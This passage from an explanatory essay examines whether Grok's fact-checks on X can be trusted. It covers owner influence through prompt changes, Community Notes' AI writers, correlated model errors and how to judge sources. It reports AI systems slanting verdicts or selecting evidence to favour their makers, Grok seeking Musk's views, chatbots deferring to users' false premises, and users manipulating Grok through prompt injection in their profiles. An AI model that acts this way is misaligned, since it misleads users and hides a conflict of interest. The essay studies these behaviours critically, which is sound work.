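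xAI did not name the person responsible. Musk grew up in South Africa and has strong public views on the subject, but that doesn't show that he asked for the change. The incident does show that one person could alter Grok's replies to everybody. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so obviously out of place. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

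An earlier change was narrower and closer to fact-checking. In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the account of xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. If that is right, the case shows that an owner's interest can affect a system without any order from the owner, because an employee can act on a guess about what would please the owner.

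It is less clear how long the effect lasted. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that Grok stopped naming Musk as the definitive answer to who spreads the most misinformation, though it still named him as a major figure. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept to a revised position on Musk when its reporter rephrased the question, and took this as a sign that the change was intentional. Yet when Nolan asked Grok similar questions, it replied that Musk amplifies disinformation. These few conversations took place while the model, the prompt and the news were all changing, so they can't show what caused the difference.

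Musk has also publicly complained about Grok's sources. In June 2025 a user asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. According to The Independent, Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and said he was working on it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that Grok's answer was correct.

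In early July, xAI changed Grok's prompt, instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users soon noticed more conservative answers. In one example from Fortune (2025), Grok said that electing more Democrats would be detrimental and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within days Grok was also posting antisemitic messages.

On another occasion, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would fix this by the morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates (WBUR, 2025). Musk has long warned about falling birth rates. He may sincerely have thought the first answer was wrong, but an owner who acts sincerely can still bias a system just as much.

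### When Grok looked up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within days users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that the behaviour surprised some experts. The software developer Willison (2025), who documented it early, thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it.

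xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, supports this. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 and xAI had made it. It then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt so that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder (2025).

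In this case, the owner's interest affected the choice of sources even though, by xAI's account, nobody had acted on that interest. The case also suggests that wording matters. "Is this true, and what is the evidence?" is less likely than "What do you think of this?" to lead the model to work out whose opinion to give.

### Did the changes alter Grok's answers?

The New York Times tested this by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the reporters recreated earlier versions of the bot by applying the system prompts xAI used at different times. This is much stronger evidence than screenshots, because the reporters could ask the same questions under each prompt and compare the answers.

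By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (summarised in FlowingData, 2025). The changes often followed complaints from Musk, so he seems able to change Grok's answers but not to control precisely how they change.

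The test doesn't show that Grok became less accurate about facts, because survey questions about ideology mostly have no correct answer. The reporters also tested the API version instead of the deployed bot, so the results may not apply to the verdicts users see.

### Do models favour their makers without being told to?

Other companies besides Musk's have this problem, and researchers have found that a model can favour its maker without being told to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would pop within five years. In each prompt, the user mentioned considering an investment in an AI company, and only the company's name changed. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

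Another of their tests is closer to fact-checking, because it measures which evidence a model chooses. The user had an interesting job and an offer of a duller but better-paid one, and asked only for research papers on how much an interesting job matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape dull jobs. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also gave more support to taking the new job when that job was at Anthropic.

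Nobody could detect this from one answer, since the paper is real and relevant in both cases. Most of the models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of their answers, but Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 54.6% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Betley and colleagues report no results for Grok, and the neutral GPT results show that a model need not favour its maker. Still, their study shows that a fact-checker could slant its evidence this way while giving only genuine links.

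Outsiders might miss such a bias if they test a model only through its API. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two AI names beside each. On the public website, GPT-4o's choices favoured its own name over Gemini's 98% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Through the API, the figure was 53%. The API version apparently had not been told which model it was, and when the researchers told it, the figure rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini.

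Word associations are very different from verdicts on posts, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models assessed job candidates. The result matters for Grok because the bot on X has information about who made it, which an API test may leave out. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions started from the same information.

### Cases from 2026

Grok now also edits Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. A mention in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing, but the error happened to suit Musk.

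Grok may have relied on articles from before the release, which would be an ordinary mistake about breaking news. We can't tell from a single case whether that or a bias in Musk's favour caused the error. The error was more serious than a bad reply in a thread, because other chatbots, including ChatGPT, sometimes use Grokipedia as a source.

Other cases go against Musk. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Grok publicly criticised him in November for the company he kept on X. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI suppresses all criticism of its owner. Under Goldman's rule, the criticism also deserves more weight than praise would, because there was no obvious reason for Grok to be biased towards Musk's critics.

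Grok's criticism of Musk doesn't always deserve much more trust than its praise of him, because users can manipulate Grok. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) describes how some users got it to make false and serious accusations against Musk in August 2026 by planting provocative text in their profiles. Grok later attributed the accusations to a prompt injection, which is text planted so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The same article recalls an earlier period when Grok praised Musk as more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus. These cases suggest that people can push Grok in either direction, and they don't show a steady bias towards its owner.

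### X's own note writer

The owner's role in Community Notes was less obvious. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of the month. The accounts were anonymous, and Indicator described the people behind them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in the article that people clearly valued notes from AI writers.

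In a September preprint on the Community Writer, the AI system that drafts notes for X, Coleman and five colleagues call it the largest user of the public interface for AI note writers. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, a joint article with two Indicator journalists, calls that an understatement. X ran six accounts with the Community Writer, and in September those accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes. So X's own bots wrote most of the published notes, in a programme X had set up so that users, and not the company, would decide what needed correcting.

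Miller and colleagues report that over four weeks in June, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 were rated Helpful. It wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X and received 55% of all views of Helpful notes. When it and at least one other writer proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

DiResta and her co-authors argue that X's accounts have advantages that have little to do with quality. About 9% of the accounts' notes become Helpful, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. But X can run its own models on its own computers, while an outsider would have to pay to produce as many drafts. Corrections also often cite other posts on X, which X's engineers can search for free. When DiResta built an AI note writer for election rumours,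 she found that she would have to pay for Grok or for access to X's data to search those posts.

Miller and colleagues explain that X designed the Community Writer to work under the same conditions as everyone else's. It runs separately from the company's internal systems, gets its posts through the same public interface, and must meet the same entry tests and quotas. They have published its code, including the full prompts. Most importantly, human contributors rate every note, and the same public scoring rule determines which ones appear.

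These replies answer some of the criticism, because published code makes it much harder to hide an instruction to spare Musk, and a slanted note would still have to get past the raters. DiResta also has an interest, since she runs a rival note writer. That matters little for the counts, which anyone can repeat using X's public data.

But equal rules can still favour whoever is already largest. New accounts can submit 10 notes a day and can earn a limit of up to 500. The Community Writer submitted 40,000 notes in June, about 1,430 a day, so X needed at least three accounts. Others can also run several accounts, but few could afford to submit that many notes. Accounts with enough Helpful notes also get access to the largest feed of doubtful posts, where the typical post is about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed. They can therefore be first to write a note, which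 earns them more Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other writers doesn't control for cost.

Nobody has published evidence that the Community Writer treats claims about Musk differently. The greater risk may be in what it leaves out, because raters can only approve or reject notes that have been written. A statistical model predicts which posts are likely to earn a Helpful note, and in June it sent only 17% of the posts in the largest feed to the note-writing models. Since notes on highly partisan subjects often fail, the system could learn to avoid many claims that Musk cares about without anyone telling it to.

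Human contributors can still fill some of these gaps. They wrote the only notes on 30% of the posts that had a Helpful note in June. A missing note doesn't prove interference. After Musk amplified the Los Angeles allegations, both human and AI writers proposed corrections, but none got enough agreement from raters to appear.

### Does Grok favour Musk's political side?

Renault and colleagues found that Grok was tougher on Republican-leaning accounts. Musk backed Donald Trump in 2024, so a bot that simply followed its owner's politics should not do this. Users who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, so Grok was not just favoring its users' side.

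This counts against a strong partisan bias, but a weaker one could still exist. Suppose that 40% of the Republican posts people ask about are false, and 25% of the Democratic ones. A bot that wrongly excused a quarter of the false Republican posts would rate 30% of Republican posts false, and still appear tougher on Republicans. But Perplexity's bot showed the same pattern, and Musk does not own Perplexity, so the posts themselves probably explain most of the difference.

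The finding also gives almost no evidence of whether Grok favors Musk's personal interests. Few of the 1.6 million requests were probably about SpaceX's finances or a lawsuit against xAI. Grok could be fair to both political parties overall and still be unreliable on those subjects.

### Why random checks would probably miss it

Suppose that 1% of the claims people ask about affect the owner, and that the owner's interest makes half of the verdicts on them wrong. Then one verdict in 200 is wrong for this reason. The chance of finding at least one of these errors in *n* random checks is

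1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

Someone who checked 100 random verdicts would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one case. A 95% chance would require about 598 checks.

Checking only claims that affect the owner is far more efficient. Each check then has a 50% chance of finding an error, and five checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. A good overall accuracy score offers little reassurance because the owner's interest lowers it by only half a percentage point in this example.

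Detection is harder than the example suggests. Both calculations assume that the user can tell when a verdict is wrong, which takes time and isn't possible for many claims about a private company. The effect could also be smaller than in the example. If the owner's interest made only one in ten of these verdicts wrong, five checks would have a 41% chance of finding an error, and the user would need 29 checks for a 95% chance.

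Ordinary mistakes also make the owner's influence harder to detect. If Grok gets 20% of its verdicts wrong on every subject, a user who checks five has a 67% chance of finding at least one error, even if Musk has no influence. She needs a comparison, such as similar claims about another billionaire or a rival company. She would need about 39 claims of each kind to distinguish a 50% error rate on claims about Musk from a 20% rate on the others by the usual statistical standards. An auditor could do this with matched pairs of claims, but few users would.

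### What a user can check alone

The most useful check is to ask, before reading the verdict, who would benefit from it. A Grok user can consider whether a post is about Musk, his companies, their competitors, a lawsuit against them or a politician he supports. If it is, she should look for a source without the same stake, even if Grok's answer seems reasonable. For most other posts, such as a football result or a recipe, she has little reason to worry about the owner's interest.

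She can also ask Grok similar questions about different names, such as whether a safety complaint against SpaceX is true and then whether a comparable complaint against a rival is. A difference in tone or in the kind of sources may be a warning, but it isn't proof, since the complaints themselves may differ. She should also check whether the evidence consists mainly of Musk's own posts, company statements or Grokipedia.

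The prompts on GitHub are worth checking when Grok's answers on a subject suddenly change. In February 2025, ordinary users spotted the line about Musk and Trump because they could read the prompt. But a published prompt doesn't show how xAI trained the model, and users have to take the company's word that the bot on X is running that version.

Anyone can open a Community Note's detail page, where purple text identifies notes that came through the AI interface. The Community Writer's published code lists the accounts that X has used for it. A user can look up the note's author in that list to find out whether the company that owns the platform also wrote the correction.

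## Does it count as evidence when other sources agree with it?

A user who cannot judge whether Grok's verdicts are accurate, or whether its owner has influenced them, can still put the same question to ChatGPT, search for a news report, or wait for a Community Note. If these sources all agree with Grok, she will probably feel surer of the answer, but their agreement should reassure her only if they could have disagreed.

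### Why a second opinion must be able to differ

Suppose the driver with the noisy car tries a third garage, where the mechanic also blames the gearbox. The mechanic's agreement is further evidence if he took the car for a drive first, but not if he phoned the first garage and repeated its diagnosis.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is. Goldman proves this with Bayesian probability, which measures evidence by how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the beliefs of two experts who both accept it. P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert accepts the claim if it is true. That expert's belief alone has the strength

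P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the agreement of both experts has the strength

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket is what the second expert adds. A blind follower accepts the claim whenever the first expert does, whether or not it is true, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and the total doesn't change. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, as long as the figure is 40% both when the first expert is right and when the first expert is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The second opinion adds weight only if

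P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not H)

In words, the second expert must be likelier to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the conclusion without the first, as another eyewitness does. Or the second expert may look for objections to the first one's reasons and find that the objections fail. So the third mechanic's opinion also counts if he heard the first diagnosis and then tested it.

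People's opinions can be dependent even if they have never met. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time. The millions say the chicken is male, and the one person says it is female. Barnett argues that the chicken is equally likely to be either, because anyone who applied the strut method correctly was bound to give the same answer. His test is whether somebody who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. Similarly, two companies' AI systems may make the same mistakes just because they were trained on much the same text, even if neither company copied the other.

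### Can a follower's agreement still count?

The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman's principle is not true in general. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he accepts that going by the number of people who agree is often a bad idea, but argues that a second opinion can count as evidence even when it depends entirely on the first, because followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a later book by Coady, gives climate science as an example. Many climate scientists may accept a finding because they trust the few colleagues who did the work. Their acceptance still gives a layperson a reason to believe it, since they are well placed to know whose work deserves trust.

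Coady also gives an everyday version of the argument, which Alves and Posselt retell in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record all rely on her, a newcomer has more reason to believe her forecast. Those people may be good judges of forecasters even if they can't predict the weather themselves.

Goldman assumes in his formula that the novice already knows how reliable the first expert is. Coady objects that a novice is usually unsure of this, and can learn about it by seeing who defers to that expert.

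Suppose two news sites publish contradictory accounts of a video, and a user has no reason to prefer either. Grok repeats the account from whichever site it ranks as more reliable, and that site is right 70% of the time. Grok's reply should then raise the user's confidence in that account from 50% to 70%, even though Grok hasn't examined the video. The reply even passes Goldman's test, because Grok is more likely to repeat a site's account when that account is right. But if Grok repeats the same site on every subject, and the user knows this, she learns nothing new from the reply.

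In practice, Coady and Goldman disagree when the user doesn't know why one source follows another. Coady would often credit the follower with some good judgement, while Goldman first wants a reason to expect that judgement. Goldman's caution suits Grok better. Grok cited accurate but irrelevant news reports to support a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, so its agreement with a source adds little to that source's credibility.

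### What agreement between two AI systems is worth

Suppose Grok and a second AI system are each right about 80% of yes/no claims, and half of the claims are true. Grok's verdict alone is then 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1. How much the second system adds depends on how often both are wrong about the same claims.

| When Grok is wrong, the second system... | Both right, out of 100 claims | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed verdict is right |
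|---|---|---|---|---|
| is wrong 20% of the time, as usual (independent errors) | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| is wrong 60% of the time | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
| is always wrong (it copies Grok) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

Goldman's second bracket gives the same results. If the two systems' errors are independent, the bracket is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which turns odds of 4 to 1 that Grok is right into 16 to 1, or 94%. In the middle row, the second system agrees with Grok 90% of the time when Grok is right and 60% of the time when Grok is wrong, so the bracket is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the odds rise only to 6 to 1.

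A user can't tell from how often two systems agree which row of the table applies to them. Two independent systems that were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of claims, and their agreed verdicts would be right 99% of the time. The pair in the middle row agree on 84% of claims, but their agreed verdicts are right only 86% of the time. Wack and Warren found roughly 80 to 84% agreement between Perplexity and Grok's clear verdicts, which could fit either case.

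### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually report shared errors as a correlation. It is 0 when the two systems' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when each system is wrong exactly when the other is. The middle row of the table has a correlation of 0.5 for two systems that are each right 80% of the time.

Recent models come close to that. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of exam-style questions and 0.38 on a harder set. In the example above, these correlations make an agreed verdict 86% and 87% likely to be right, respectively. Choosing a system from a different company helps only a little. On the mixed set, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different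 ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which would make an agreed verdict about 90% likely to be right. Even so, they calculate that the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This comes from a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is their average correlation. Here it gives 10 / 2.89. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges.

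Hossain and colleagues found that this dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (The 60% in the table instead measures how often the second system is wrong at all.) Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark others, and the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted mistakes they shared. Scoring Grok with another chatbot therefore risks making Grok look more accurate than it is.

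The majority answer from many models can be less accurate than the answer from one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same answer, which could then win the vote.

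Sometimes every model is wrong. Chen's 15 models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. All 67 models in a larger pool, including Grok 4.3, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. If every model were wrong about a yes/no claim, they would all give the same answer, and a user would see unanimous confirmation.

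Human forecasters seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is loose, since the people answered different questions and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once. But a gap this large suggests that a second person's opinion usually adds more evidence than that of a second chatbot of similar accuracy.

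A user learns least from asking the same system again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which 53 graduate students put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On the science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version was less consistent but about as accurate. These were old models and very hard questions, so Grok's consistent verdicts on posts are probably wrong less often. Still, repeating the question is more useful for finding unreliable verdicts than for confirming consistent ones.

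None of these studies used posts from X, so the correlation between Grok and, say, ChatGPT on real fact-checking requests could be higher or lower. Based on the research so far, a second chatbot's agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than you might expect from the 94% in the first row.

### When the sources have read each other

Exam questions also leave out the web searches that chatbots on X run before they answer. Two chatbots with very different training can still agree because both opened the same article.

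AI fact-checkers have a limited choice of articles. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, and that her AI note writer couldn't necessarily read what election officials posted on Facebook or X. It had to wait until a reporter or professional fact-checker published the same information elsewhere. Other companies' systems probably face many of the same blocks, which would lead them all to rely on the same few news sites.

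Sometimes one AI system uses another's output as evidence. ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia, which Grok edits, so a user who checks Grok against ChatGPT may get Grok's own work back. Grok can also draw on fact-checks written by people. Once the fake airport video had a Community Note, a user who compared the note with Grok's replies would usually have found that they agreed, but many of those replies were only repeating the note.

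X's own AI note writer may also use the same model as Grok. If one of its notes agrees with Grok's reply, the user has two answers from closely related systems, though human raters have at least reviewed the note.

### How the bridging algorithm decides which notes appear

That human review makes Community Notes different from a second chatbot. The bridging algorithm turns the raters' judgements into a decision in four steps.

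1. Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm turns these ratings into the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from that person's past ratings. Nobody declares a party. People who tend to like the same notes end up close together on a scale, and people who like opposite notes end up far apart.
3. It estimates two things about each note: which side the note appeals to, and how helpful it is once that appeal is taken out.
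4. It shows the note to everyone if the helpfulness score is high enough.

The third step relies on an equation that predicts how a rater will rate a note:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. If raters on one side find a note helpful and raters on the other side find it unhelpful, the last term accounts for the ratings and the note gets little or no credit for helpfulness. In the 2022 version, then called Birdwatch, a note needed a helpfulness score of 0.40. X has since added more models and checks, but the principle is the same.

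A simplified example shows why a note's popularity is not enough. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Ratings | Share of raters who approve | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides approves | 100% | 0.50 | Yes |
| 90 raters on one side approve and 10 on the other reject | 90% | 0 | No |
| 70% of each side approve | 70% | 0.20 | No |
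| 100 raters approve, all from one side | 100% | about 0.08 | No |

When only one side approves of a note, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely suits that side. The 2022 version of the scoring algorithm penalised a high helpfulness score five times as heavily as a strong viewpoint, so it attributed most of the approval to viewpoint.

Barnett's test helps explain why this design is sensible. If a Democrat approves a note correcting a Republican senator, it is easy to guess that other Democrats will too, so their ratings add little evidence. A Republican's approval is harder to predict, so it adds more. Someone who dislikes a note's conclusion also has a motive to look for its mistakes.

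But the algorithm measures whether raters have different viewpoints, not whether they have independent knowledge of the subject. Two raters from opposite parties may both rely on the same mistaken news report, or neither may know anything about the subject. A clear, polite note with several links can persuade both and still be wrong. Helpful status means that people who usually disagree found a note helpful, which is only indirect evidence that it is true.

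### What raters approve, and what they stop

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a final rating, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

These figures measure approval, and the study didn't check whether the notes were correct. The 88.8% also covers only the 6,391 AI notes, about a fifth, that received a final rating. Most of the rest had too few ratings or support from only one side. Politically contested notes, where users most need help, are the most likely to be left out. Still, AI notes also did better on politics, where X displayed 15.8% of them compared with 5.7% of human notes.

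One reason may be that AI notes are well suited to the test. All of them included a link, and raters were less likely to fault them for bias or speculation. The sites they cited most included Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact, so many of the notes probably passed on the work of journalists and professional fact-checkers. That makes them more likely to be right, but an AI note that cites PolitiFact isn't a second source for a user who has already read PolitiFact.

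Rejection by raters is an equally imperfect guide to whether a note is accurate. For about half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, the rater's reason was that the post didn't need a note. The R Street Institute describes a rejected note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

Raters also catch false drafts. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes that raters blocked. One claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a private citizen, though he was in his second term at the time. Another chatbot with the same outdated information might not have caught these errors.

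The check protects only people who wait for its result. In October 2025 an AI writer drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston came from 2017. The video was new, and the note never passed. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted. Anyone who saw a screenshot could easily have mistaken one AI system's error for a conclusion that many people had agreed on.

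The algorithm also holds back accurate notes. DiResta describes a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election that began when an influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating the count. People presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud. Professional fact-checkers answered the claim quickly, but none of the proposed notes correcting it passed. Anyone who took the missing note as a sign that the rumour was true or unsettled would have been wrong. In the published data, such notes are hard to tell from notes that almost nobody rated, since both usually keep the status "Needs More Ratings".

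An organised group could also fake the agreement that the algorithm looks for. If half its members rated ordinary notes as one party's supporters would, and half as the other's would, the algorithm would place them on opposite sides. It would then treat their shared approval of a note as agreement between opponents. The R Street Institute raises a related worry that a few AI operators who write large numbers of notes could game the system or introduce a consistent slant. X publishes individual ratings under pseudonyms (the R Street Institute used data with 35.5 million of them), so researchers can search for suspicious patterns, but a user who sees only the finished note cannot.

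### Which agreement a user can check

Users can easily find sources that agree with Grok, but they usually have much more trouble judging whether those sources are independent. How much they can find out about this depends on the kind of source.

| What agrees with Grok's verdict | What the user can check | What she usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, asked again | Whether the second reply uses new evidence | Whether the same flaw in the model caused both answers |
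| Another chatbot | Whether the two link to the same pages | How far their training overlaps |
| A Community Note | Whether it appeared before Grok's reply, and whether an AI account wrote it | What the raters knew, and whether they checked the sources |
| Several news reports | Whether they all credit the same agency, witness or post | Whether reporters confirmed it separately without saying so |
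| A professional fact-checker's article | How the author reached the conclusion | Usually little, if the article explains its method |

Which came first is one of the easiest things to check. If Grok answered before the note or article existed, Grok can't have copied it. The note may still have been copied from Grok, so it's worth opening the note's links to see whether they lead to evidence of another kind.

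A user who pastes Grok's reply into a second chatbot and asks whether it is right makes the second answer depend on the first, because the chatbot starts from Grok's reasoning. She will learn more by asking about the original post in neutral words and then comparing the two answers.

The best confirmation comes from someone who checked the claim in a different way, as Gizmodo's journalists did when they found the original of the White House dinner photograph. Their finding is stronger evidence than agreement among any number of chatbots that looked at the same altered copy. For a claim about a new law, the equivalent would be a reporter who quotes the text of the bill.

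A second chatbot is more useful when it disagrees with Grok. In the middle row of the table of 100 claims, the two systems disagree on 16, and Grok is wrong on 8 of those. A disagreement therefore lowers the chance that Grok is right from 80% to 50%, which is a good reason to look further. But Grok is also wrong on 12 claims where the second system agrees with it, and comparing the answers will not reveal those errors.

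## Can a user judge the reasons and sources it gives?

A user who can't judge how accurate Grok's past verdicts were or find an independent second source can still examine the reply itself. It sometimes gives reasons or names a report, which she may be able to check without being an expert.

### Two ways an argument can earn trust

Goldman describes two ways an expert's argument can give a novice good reason to believe its conclusion. In the first, which he calls direct argumentative justification, the novice has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. For example, a mechanic who blames a noise on a wheel bearing might lift the car and spin that wheel, which grinds, and then the others, which don't. The driver now has their own reason to think the noise comes from that wheel, and the mechanic's reputation matters much less.

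Goldman thinks novices can seldom judge an expert's reasons. They don't know all of the reasons, can't judge how strongly the reasons support the conclusion, and don't know most of the objections. They also tend to hear a shortened version of the argument, and replies on X are shorter than most such versions.

The second way is indirect. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert answers every point the rival makes, while the rival never manages to answer back. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, by which he means more than skill at debating, and he treats it as a fallible sign of expertise.

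### Why a good performance is weak evidence from a chatbot

The indirect method works with people because it is hard to keep answering a well-informed opponent without knowing the subject. But a language model trained on huge amounts of text writes relevant, well-organised answers whether its verdict is right or wrong.

Suppose a verdict is 80% likely to be right, and the human expert or chatbot that gave it then answers an objection convincingly. A human expert might do so 95% of the time when right but only 30% of the time when wrong, so a convincing answer raises the chance that the verdict is right to about 93%. If a chatbot does so 95% of the time when right and 90% of the time when wrong, a convincing answer raises the chance only to about 81%. These numbers are invented, but fluency adds so little here because the chatbot answers convincingly almost as often when it is wrong as when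 it is right.

Companies also have a reason to make their chatbots sound knowledgeable. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide when people pay well for an impressive manner.

Besides, most exchanges on X aren't debates. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 17.8% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, while 12.5% challenged a view or looked for arguments. A user can raise objections herself, but if Grok changes its answer, she may have found a real mistake or Grok may simply have agreed with her.

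In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, including Grok 4, about stories the BBC had published the same day. Systems that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% to 70% right when the question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The test did not involve long arguments, but it suggests that a chatbot's agreement with a confident user is poor evidence that the user is right.

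This leaves the direct method, which depends on whether the reply contains anything the user can check.

### How often Grok names a source

Wack and Warren sorted Grok's answers from early 2026 by the evidence they offered.

| What the reply offered | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A named source or a link | A link, or the name of a specific outlet, professional fact-checker, document or institution | 30.4% |
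| Unnamed sources | Phrases such as "reports say" or "searches show" | 59.8% |
| No evidence | A verdict on its own | 9.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the source labels and also sorted the verdicts. The two people who checked its work looked only at the verdicts, so nobody knows how often its source labels were wrong. The labelling rule was also generous. It counted a reply that only mentioned the BBC the same as one that linked to a BBC article, and one named source for a minor detail was enough. The share of replies in which a user could trace the verdict itself is therefore probably below 30.4%.

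Grok usually cites only a small share of the pages it finds. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied donated chats, including those of 100 Grok users. When Grok searched the web, it found about 41 pages per answer and cited 0.7. ChatGPT found a similar number and cited four. The study covered chats with Grok, not its replies on X, and the files that users exported may have left out some links.

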